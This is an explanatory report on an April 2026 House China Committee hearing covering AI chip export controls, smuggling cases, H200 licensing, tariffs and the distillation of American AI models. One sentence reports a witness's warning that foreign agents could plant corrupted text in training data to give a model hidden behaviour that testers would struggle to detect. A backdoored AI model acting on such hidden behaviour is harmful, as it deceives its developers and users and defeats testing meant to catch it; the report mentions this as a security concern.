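# The April 2026 House China Committee Hearing on AI Chip Smuggling

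## The hearing and the export rules behind it

On 16 April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Much of it concerned AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The most sought-after chips come from Nvidia, a Californian company. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US government licence to send the most powerful chips to China. Chinese companies still use American chips. They buy the types that the US government allows and rent time on chips in other countries, and American prosecutors say some buy from smugglers.

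In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, called the smuggling "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement". His main example was a $2.5 billion case that the Justice Department had announced the month before.

### The committee, its powers and its witnesses

The committee's website calls it the Select Committee on China, though its official name gives its subject as "the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party". A select committee is one that the House sets up for a particular subject, alongside the standing committees that handle bills. The House created this one in January 2023 with *H. Res. 11* (2023), which gave it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution". Its job at first was to investigate China's economic, technological and security progress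 and its competition with the United States. When the House renewed the committee in January 2025, it changed the job to making recommendations on "countering" the threats that the Chinese Communist Party poses, according to *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (Hudiburg, 2025), a guide from Congress's research service. The Clerk of the House's official membership page, *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States*, lists 13 Republican seats and 11 Democratic ones. Ro Khanna of California is the ranking member, or senior Democrat.

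The committee has most of the powers of other House committees, but it cannot legislate. It can hold public hearings and compel people to testify or hand over documents. The Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* let the chairman issue subpoenas without a vote. The committee can also attract attention, as it did on 1 December 2026, when it joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee in questioning Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in a transcribed interview. It published Moolenaar's verdict that evening under the title *Jensen Huang Has Been Very Naive About the Challenge We Face From China* (2026).

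The House China Committee cannot turn its recommendations into law. It must submit its findings and proposals to the standing committees by 31 December 2026. The Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, and it had scheduled a markup (a session for amending and voting on bills) for 22 April, six days after the hearing. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, urged Foreign Affairs members to vote for fifteen bills on export controls and the agency that runs them.

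A committee also cannot find anyone guilty. Witnesses testify under oath, but members do not take one for their opening statements, and Moolenaar's prepared text contains a small error. According to that text, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and an alleged conspirator used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels and then put the labels on the boxes of fake servers. The Department of Justice's announcement of the case, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the use of the hair dryer to a different defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and an unnamed broker. The department also cautions that every fact in its account is an allegation.

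The three witnesses all came from think tanks. The Select Committee Democrats' *Select Committee to Hold Hearing on China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (2026), a notice to the press, lists them:

- Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator
- Yusuf Mahmood, director of AI and emerging technology at the America First Policy Institute
- Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, where he works in the John L. Thornton China Center

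Nobody testified for the agencies that enforce the controls or for the companies that make the chips and servers, which limited what the hearing could add on smuggling. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (Alperovitch, 2026) covers the recent criminal cases one by one, but its footnotes for them cite Justice Department announcements. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) mostly covers the theft and copying of AI models. The committee added some material of its own in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a report it released that morning.

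Khanna questioned the witnesses, but André Carson of Indiana gave the opening statement for the Democrats. In *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*, Carson agreed with Moolenaar that the government should pursue people who break the export rules. He disagreed with the chairman about the Trump administration's immigration limits and research cuts, which he thought would cause the United States to lose its lead.

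### What an AI chip is, and why the United States controls it

Most of the AI chips in the smuggling cases are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Training an AI model involves similar work on a far larger scale. Leading models need more than one chip, so manufacturers such as Super Micro mount several AI chips in a single computer, called an AI server, and data centres link large numbers of servers together. The resulting processing power is usually called compute.

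The licence requirement covers servers as well as loose chips. Most of the smuggled chips in the court cases travelled inside servers, which are bulky and carry serial numbers that an inspector can check.

The official reason for the control is that AI chips are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military applications. The same GPU can run a shopping assistant or a military simulation, and a seller cannot tell from the order which it will be. Distinguishing the two is even harder in China, where the government's policy of "military-civil fusion" seeks to put commercial technology to military use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists that policy among the concerns behind the controls. It also notes that some people want the controls on advanced chips lifted. They argue that sales would help American firms compete and might keep Chinese customers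 dependent on them, while a ban encourages China to develop its own chips.

### How the control works

The legal basis for the export rules is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed regulations, keeps the list of controlled goods and decides on licence applications. As well as exports from the United States, the Act covers re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, whether the sender is American or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026). A separate provision, the foreign direct product rule, extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Without it, chips that Nvidia designs in California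 and has made in Taiwan could more easily fall outside US controls.

Whether a chip needs a licence for China depends first on how powerful it is. BIS's main measure is total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The first rules, in 2022, also took account of how fast chips could pass data to each other, so Nvidia cut that speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the altered chips, the A800 and H800, in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its models. BIS responded a year later with new thresholds for total processing performance and for performance density, which is roughly processing performance per unit of chip area, so slowing the connection no longer got a chip around the rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200,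 Nvidia's best chip of the previous generation, has nine times more processing power than the thresholds permit.

The next test is where the chip is going and who is buying it. China, including Hong Kong, belongs to a group of countries under a US arms embargo, and controlled AI chips need a licence to go there. They also need one when the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in such a country, even if the delivery address is in Malaysia or Germany. Without this rule, any Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

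The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews many applications to export these chips under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, although BIS can still approve them. It reviews others case by case, with no presumption against them. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) combines the two standards oddly. A Chinese company that wants H200s delivered to Shanghai can now get case-by-case review, but the presumption of denial still applies if it wants the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

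Buyers outside the embargoed countries with no Chinese parent faced much looser rules at the time of the hearing. A genuinely Malaysian or Thai company, for example, could in practice order advanced AI chips without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that BIS added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil only in November 2026, citing the risk of diversion. Much of the smuggling in the court cases exploited the difference between buyers who needed a licence and those who didn't.

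BIS also controls exports through its Entity List, which names foreign companies and other organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them with controlled goods. BIS added 42 Chinese entities in March 2025 and another 23 that September. However, companies can reorganise faster than officials can update the list. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly transferred some research teams and design capabilities with it. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed licensing technology from American firms.

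The rules have changed direction several times since 2022:

- October 2022: BIS placed the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, under control for China.
- October 2023: BIS brought in the A800 and H800 and applied licence requirements worldwide to certain uses on behalf of companies with headquarters in China.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world that sorted countries into three tiers.
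- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, though it formally removed most of it from the regulations only in November 2026.
- Spring and summer 2025: BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and then approved sales of it.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

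At the time of the hearing, a Chinese company could apply to buy an H200 but had almost no chance of getting a licence for one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

### From a lawful-looking sale to smuggling

An invented case shows how the terms in the indictments relate to each other. An AI company in Shenzhen wants 200 servers with Blackwell chips and knows that BIS will refuse a licence. A broker registers a business called Example Cloud in Kuala Lumpur. Example Cloud orders the servers from a manufacturer in California and signs a statement that the servers will stay in its own data centre. The manufacturer ships them to Malaysia. A week later, a freight company repacks them in plain boxes and sends them to Shenzhen.

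The Shenzhen company is the end user because it ultimately runs the chips, even though the order names someone else. Example Cloud is a front company that poses as the real buyer to hide the end user. Diversion is sending the servers on to China after an export that appeared lawful. Transshipment, here the routing through Malaysia, is an ordinary part of trade and not an offence in itself. The crime here is re-exporting the servers to China without a licence and lying about who would use them.

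Suppose instead that Example Cloud had left the servers in Kuala Lumpur and rented them to the Shenzhen company over the internet, an arrangement called remote access. No server would have gone to China, so customs officers would have had nothing to intercept.

BIS writes and enforces the export rules, and the Commerce Department sends inspectors to check that servers are where the buyer claims to keep them. BIS and the FBI investigate criminal cases, and Justice Department prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, usually under the Export Control Reform Act. All three took part in the $2.5 billion case, in which the Justice Department alleges that the conspirators filled a rented warehouse with non-working replica servers to get past a Commerce Department inspection. The indictment had been public for four weeks when Moolenaar cited it, and the case had not yet gone to trial.

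## The argument put to the committee

Moolenaar opened with smuggling and used it to support a broader argument that China depends on Western technology. He argued that Chinese companies cannot keep up in AI without foreign chipmaking machines, American chips and American models. In his account, they buy what the law allows and steal the rest, so Congress should pass laws that stop both. Someone could accept that China depends on the West and still doubt that cutting off the supply is wise, because a country that cannot buy something has more reason to learn to make it. One of the three witnesses gave roughly that warning.

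Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, began with chip manufacturing. Chinese chipmakers cannot yet make 5-nanometre chips in large numbers, which by his count puts them at least seven years behind the leading manufacturers. (Smaller nanometre numbers refer to newer generations of manufacturing, which fit more transistors in the same space.) Chinese AI chips are therefore weaker and scarcer than Nvidia's, so Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia or get them from smugglers. They still do not have enough, so Chinese developers copy from American AI models. Moolenaar quoted the founder of DeepSeek, the best-known of those developers: "Our problem has never been funding, it's the embargo on high-end chips."

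### The eight findings and the word "steal"

The supporting evidence is in the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). It draws mainly on press reports, Justice Department announcements, company disclosures and the committee's own earlier investigations. Under the heading "What China Can Buy", the committee found that:

- China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, despite the restrictions.
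- Chinese companies lawfully buy large volumes of advanced AI chips.
- They also get around the chip controls by using chips in other countries through the cloud.

Under "What China Must Steal", it found that:

- Chinese factories keep restricted chipmaking machines running, because US officials struggle to check where the machines end up and outside firms can service them.
- Chinese firms use shell companies to order chips from foreign foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs.
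- Smuggling networks bring restricted AI chips into China.
- Chinese developers use fraud on a large scale to extract the abilities of American AI models.
- Weak enforcement and small penalties do not deter violators.

The committee attached a recommendation to each finding and asked Congress to pass six bills.

The House Select Committee on China says it uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" and that existing law does not clearly cover some of the conduct it describes. One of its examples is theft in the ordinary sense. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking the company's trade secrets while secretly working for a Chinese start-up. Smuggling is different because the Chinese buyer normally pays for the chips.

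Other conduct on the list may not be a crime. The committee wants BIS to "clarify" that servicing certain machines in advanced Chinese factories breaks the export rules. It also wants Congress to define the copying of AI models, and the State Department to refer suitable cases to prosecutors, who would decide whether the laws on espionage and computer fraud apply. These requests would be unnecessary if the law were already clear. Moolenaar's phrase about buying and stealing puts Ding's crimes in the same category as conduct that a court might find lawful.

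### Machines, foundries and copied models

Four of the findings concern chipmaking machines, foundry orders and AI models, not finished AI chips. The largest sum is the $38 billion that the committee calculated China spent in 2024 on products and services from foreign equipment makers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Applied Materials of California. Much of this trade was legal. The United States and its allies ban exports to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print a chip's pattern. They restrict the older deep ultraviolet machines only for some Chinese factories. China's share of ASML's sales of those older machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

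The committee regards the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines as its best precedent. The first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to block them in 2019, and Chinese factories still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. The committee would like to extend that countrywide approach to the older machines, but America no longer supplies much of the equipment. Alperovitch told the committee that China's imports of chipmaking equipment grew from $10.7 billion in 2016 to $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23 percent to 9 percent. An American ban would do little unless the Netherlands and Japan joined it or Washington used the foreign direct product rule to control their companies' sales.

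The foundry finding rests mostly on one case. In October 2024, researchers found that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had also made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, although Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. The part was a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that manufacturers combine with others to build a processor. According to the committee, TSMC had made nearly three million of these chiplets for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own products and passed them to Huawei.

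This case helps show how far China has come on its own. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, cites an examination of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, which found processing silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Some of the apparently Chinese manufacturing was therefore Taiwanese and South Korean. This finding supports Moolenaar's claim of dependence better than most of the evidence in the opening statement.

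The finding on AI models concerns distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Developers permit some uses of it. The committee objects to people opening thousands of accounts under false details, sending an American model huge numbers of questions, and training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Mahmood, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges.

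The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the accusers' logs. Still, OpenAI and Google described similar campaigns, although not all of those Google described came from China. The committee also found services in China that openly resell access to American models. One of them, CloseAI, includes a "ban cost" in its prices to cover the accounts it expects to lose. The committee acknowledges in an endnote that it has not confirmed whether the American companies had traced abuse to the services it names.

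Nobody at the hearing could measure how much distillation had helped, and Mahmood conceded that the effect was hard to estimate. He still considered distillation a likely explanation for why Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones so consistently, since he expected independent research to produce a more irregular gap. This is weak evidence, because a steady gap could also come from Chinese researchers reading American papers, or from both countries adding computing power at similar rates. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, agreed that the distillation campaigns were serious but argued that copying can improve a model only so far. Chinese labs have published real advances, such as a DeepSeek method that lowers the computation and memory a model needs. This makes it hard to accept the committee's strongest claim, that without Western supply and stolen capabilities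 "China could not field a competitive AI industry."

### Where the speakers disagreed

Khanna asked the witnesses whether distillation was the most significant threat. Their answers appear in the House Select Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Chan called it a major issue but thought access to compute was "up there" too. Mahmood turned to the theft of model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up a finished model. Alperovitch said leading researchers had consistently attributed China's rapid progress to distillation and access to American chips.

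In written testimony, Alperovitch was more categorical: "It all comes down to compute." He argued that both countries have good researchers and plenty of money, so chips are the "binding constraint", the one shortage that holds China back. He also expects AI systems to start speeding up their own development, which could give the first country to reach that point a permanent lead. He concluded that the United States should grant no licences for advanced AI chips to China, "period", and compared selling them to selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race. His argument depends heavily on the lead being permanent. If any lead in AI is temporary, delaying China by a year or two is worth less, and the drawbacks of the controls matter more.

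Mahmood disagreed with Alperovitch about China's resources. He thought China was short of capital and talent as well as chips, and he worried most about American secrets leaking out. Chip export controls can't stop a thief from copying a model's weights and getting the model without paying to train it, though the thief would still need chips to run it. Mahmood's evidence is uneven. The Ding conviction shows that an insider took valuable documents about Google's AI data centres, but his claim that foreign governments regularly steal weights relied on the beliefs of unnamed insiders. He also warned that Chinese agents could plant corrupted text in American companies' training data, giving a model hidden behaviour that testers would struggle to find. His proposals included security standards for AI companies and $50 million to $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,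 a small Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models.

Chan questioned whether there was a single race to win. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers care less about building an AI that can match people at almost everything than about getting useful AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Chinese companies concentrate on making models cheap to run, giving them away so developers everywhere adopt them, and putting AI into robots and vehicles. A country can do well at all of that with models slightly behind the best.

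Chan took a middle position on the controls. They have slowed Chinese developers by making large amounts of compute harder to get. They have also pushed the Chinese government and Chinese companies to work urgently on building chips without American technology. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent before 2023. That change is weaker evidence of the quality of Chinese chips than it might seem, since US law had kept Nvidia's best products out of the market. Chan would keep the limits on the most advanced chips and on sales to the Chinese military, but put most of the effort into American electricity supply, freely available American models and computing power for universities.

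Carson, who backed enforcement, criticised the Trump administration's immigration limits, including a $100,000 fee on a type of visa that AI researchers often use. Carson also objected to the Defense Department's contract dispute with the maker of Claude, calling it an attempt to put a leading American AI company out of business. Greg Stanton of Arizona pointed out that most advanced packaging, in which manufacturers assemble silicon into a finished chip, still happens overseas.

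Carson and Mahmood drew different conclusions from the same statistic, that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States took their first degree in China. Carson cited it to show that America needs immigrants. Mahmood cited it as a security risk, because Chinese law requires citizens to assist the intelligence services. These points are compatible, since the Ding case shows that the risk exists, but the United States would lose more than a third of its top AI researchers if it shut these people out.

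### Testing the compute argument

Moolenaar, the chairman, argued that China is far behind the United States in chip production. He said that Huawei had "proudly announced" it would produce 750,000 of its new 950PR chips, and that this amounted to less than one week of American production after adjusting for quality. The number does not appear to have come from an announcement. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, attributed it in March to two unnamed insiders, who said that Huawei planned to ship about that many chips during the year.

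The comparison itself is sound. Epoch AI measures the processing power of different chips in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. It rates the 950PR at about half an H100. The table below uses its estimates for 2026, and the last column shows how long Nvidia would take to produce the same processing power.

| | Chips | Equivalent in H100s | Days of Nvidia's production |
|---|---|---|---|
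| Huawei's 950PR | 750,000 | about 380,000 | 6 |
| All Huawei AI chips | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 14 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million | 365 |

Adding the chips of other American designers would bring the six days down further. But Moolenaar counted only one of Huawei's products, and Huawei's full range comes to about two weeks. Other Chinese companies make AI chips too. Without the adjustment for quality, 750,000 chips is more than six weeks of Nvidia's production. Processing power on paper also leaves out memory and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software makes its real position worse than it looks from these numbers.

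The committee probably understated Huawei's past production. It cited an estimate by US officials that the company could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000, many of them with foreign parts. Even so, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result in December 2025 by comparing the two companies' published plans.

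It is harder to show that the gap in chip production decides who has the best AI. Mahmood put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026), an attendee's account of the hearing, cites a Stanford University finding that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent. That percentage depends heavily on how the test is scored, so the lag in months is probably more informative. Both leads are small compared with the 25-fold difference in chip production.

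Chan attributes the closeness to a mix of efficient methods, smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Another, simpler reason may be that a company following a few months behind needs much less compute. Mahmood mentions that experiments consume most of the computing power at many leading AI companies, and a follower can see which experiments worked and skip many of the failures. If so, compute affects who leads more than how closely others can follow. Alperovitch's argument is then strong if being first matters enormously, but much weaker if Chan is right that the benefits come from using AI widely.

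Alperovitch may also have dismissed money as a limit too quickly. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four large American technology companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks Chinese companies spend less because they cannot get the chips to fill huge data centres. Licensed sales of H200s could test this. If Chinese companies get large numbers of the chips and their spending jumps, the chip shortage was what limited it.

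DeepSeek's experience supports parts of both Alperovitch's case and Chan's. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train a model on Huawei chips, could not complete the training even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's own systems now run its V4 model on Huawei chips. Demand has pushed up the price of Huawei's 950PR chip by about 20 percent, and the company probably cannot make enough to meet it. Chinese chips seem to have become good enough for running models sooner than for training them.

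Chan's warning that the controls will eventually speed up China's chip industry is plausible, but this could take a long time. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Epoch AI attributes much of this disadvantage to controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. On that reading, smuggling AI servers undermines the limits on China's imports of finished chips, but not the controls that hold back its own production.

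### The Chinese government's position

On 10 April, before the hearing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the committee had gone to a "near hysterical extent" in trying to contain China, according to CGTN's *Chinese Foreign Ministry* (2026). Mao was answering a question about a tip line for reporting research ties with China's defence industry, not about chips.

A week after the hearing, the White House accused China of stealing from American AI labs "on an industrial scale" (Zhou, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*, 2026). Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the accusations "utterly groundless" the next day (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). On 25 April, China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) responded to the export control bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed three days earlier. It accused the United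 States of stretching the idea of national security too far and promised "necessary measures" if the bills became law.

Guo made much the same complaint in November, after BIS extended its licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes Guo objecting to "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning American control over trade between China and other countries. Guo was objecting to the rules themselves, so the objection would stand even if prosecutors proved every smuggling charge. The officials did not discuss the smuggling cases in any of these statements.

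## Chips China can buy legally

The House China Committee named two kinds of American AI chip that Chinese companies can legally buy. Some, such as Nvidia's L20 and L2, perform just below the level at which BIS requires a licence. Others, chiefly the older H200, need a licence but have a fair chance of being approved. The committee expected the H200 to become a major source of computing power, but by early December 2026 only tens of thousands seem to have entered mainland China with Beijing's approval. The Chinese government had done more than the American government to keep them out.

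McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the rules also let sellers supply AI chips to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States, although sending those chips on to China would still require a licence.

### Chips just under the threshold

BIS's thresholds are fixed numbers, so a company can design chips that fall just below them. Nvidia did this with the L20 and L2 after BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China described sales of both chips as "relatively limited".

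Demand for weaker chips then grew sharply. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards. Nvidia designed this card for powerful desktop computers, not data centres, and it complies with the export rules. Chinese customers had ordered more than six million in total, at least twice as many as Nvidia could make for the whole world in 2027.

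The companies want the cards mainly for inference (running finished models), according to *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Inference generally needs less computing power than training, so a workstation card can be useful for it. A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped Washington would allow something better.

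These orders seem to support Alperovitch's claim that China is short of chips rather than money, since three companies were apparently ready to commit more than $35 billion to second-best cards. But the orders may overstate what the companies would actually pay. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to expect as little as 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for, and customers who expect a small share have a reason to ask for too much. At that rate, the three companies would receive 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion.

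The committee thinks fixed thresholds encourage this kind of workaround. It wants Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require licences for more sales, and the SCALE Act, which would tie the limits to what China can make for itself.

### The conditions for an H200 licence

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China. BIS changed its rules to match on 15 January 2026, without asking for public comment. The new policy covers chips already on sale in the United States that have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. BIS can still refuse any application.

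One of several conditions protecting American customers limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of what customers in the United States have received for use in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts from the chip's first commercial shipment and measures the total in processing performance, which for a single model amounts to counting chips. Because past sales count, the cap could allow large exports immediately. If American customers had already received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send up to 500,000 to China.

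The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The certification does not mention memory or packaging, whose shortages most worried the committee.

The chips also may not go to military or military-intelligence users, weapons programmes or organisations on the Entity List. The exporter must describe to BIS the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers.

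The rule is strict about remote access because a Chinese cloud company could otherwise buy the chips and rent them to a barred user. The exporter must list every intended remote user that is in China or one of seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, or that has a parent company there. A cloud company may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with users not named in the licence unless BIS agrees. Alibaba often publishes the weights of its models. Read literally, the rule would require it to get American permission before doing so for a model trained on licensed H200s.

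BIS promises to routinely check the certifications, using any method it considers appropriate. Much of the evidence would be inside Chinese data centres, which American officials cannot visit at will.

Finally, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. Testing would catch an exporter who shipped a more powerful chip labeled as an H200, but it cannot show who will use the chip after it arrives.

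*BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns exporters about the cost of gathering the information for a license application and the risk of certifying it. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year.

### The 25 percent tariff

An H200 has to enter the United States before Nvidia can sell it to China under the new policy, even though TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. The required testing has to happen on American soil, and BIS still presumes denial of licenses for chips sent from abroad, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) emphasises. On arrival, the chip incurs a 25 percent tariff, which the administration introduced the same month as the policy.

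Trump had earlier described the payment as 25 percent of the proceeds and called it a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). "Tariff" is accurate because the chips enter the United States before they go to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money when the chips arrive rather than when they leave.

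The tariff is separate from the licence requirement. It does not appear in BIS's rule, and paying it does not entitle anyone to a licence. It does nothing for security, and it gives the government a financial interest in sales that BIS is supposed to judge on security grounds. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million from the $2.4 billion of licensed products that Nvidia sold to China between late July and late October 2026. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the arrangement infuriated people who wanted to deprive Chinese labs of computing power.

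### How many H200s reached China

In April, H200 sales looked likely to give China a large new supply of AI chips. The committee cited reports that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI companies. Chinese cloud providers had reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands more.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Licences were not the main obstacle, because the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the American allowance at up to 100,000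 chips per company.

Beijing restricted purchases more tightly than Washington did. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training, and total approvals might be fewer than 200,000. For inference, officials wanted them to use Chinese chips first. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). That month, Nvidia was so unsure of further sales that it still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

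By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, pending approval to enter the mainland.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The quarter's $2.4 billion in sales would come to only $4,000 per chip, and H200s cost many times that. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips. Earlier sales cannot easily make up the difference, given what Kessler told Congress in July. The sources may have counted chips that customers had ordered but not yet received, or they may have been wrong.

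On 17 November Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress was running the company after Huang's resignation, though it reinstated him later that month. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. A stockpile of chips that customers could not import would be reason enough, but American politics may have contributed. Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

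The mood in Congress was hostile by then. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security. Both remarks are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

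### The case for selling

Nvidia has a commercial interest in regaining the Chinese market, where Huang has said its share of AI data-centre chips is effectively zero. He also argues that the sales serve the United States. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", and in December he defended licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence. He warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

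The influence comes largely from software. Most Chinese AI companies write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. The Chinese alternatives are split among a dozen chipmakers whose software is incompatible. As long as developers can get Nvidia chips, they have little reason to switch. If they can't, they have to make Huawei's software work, and each improvement makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Huawei also gets their money, which it can spend on better chips.

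The Trump administration makes a similar argument. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January rule, Kessler said controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

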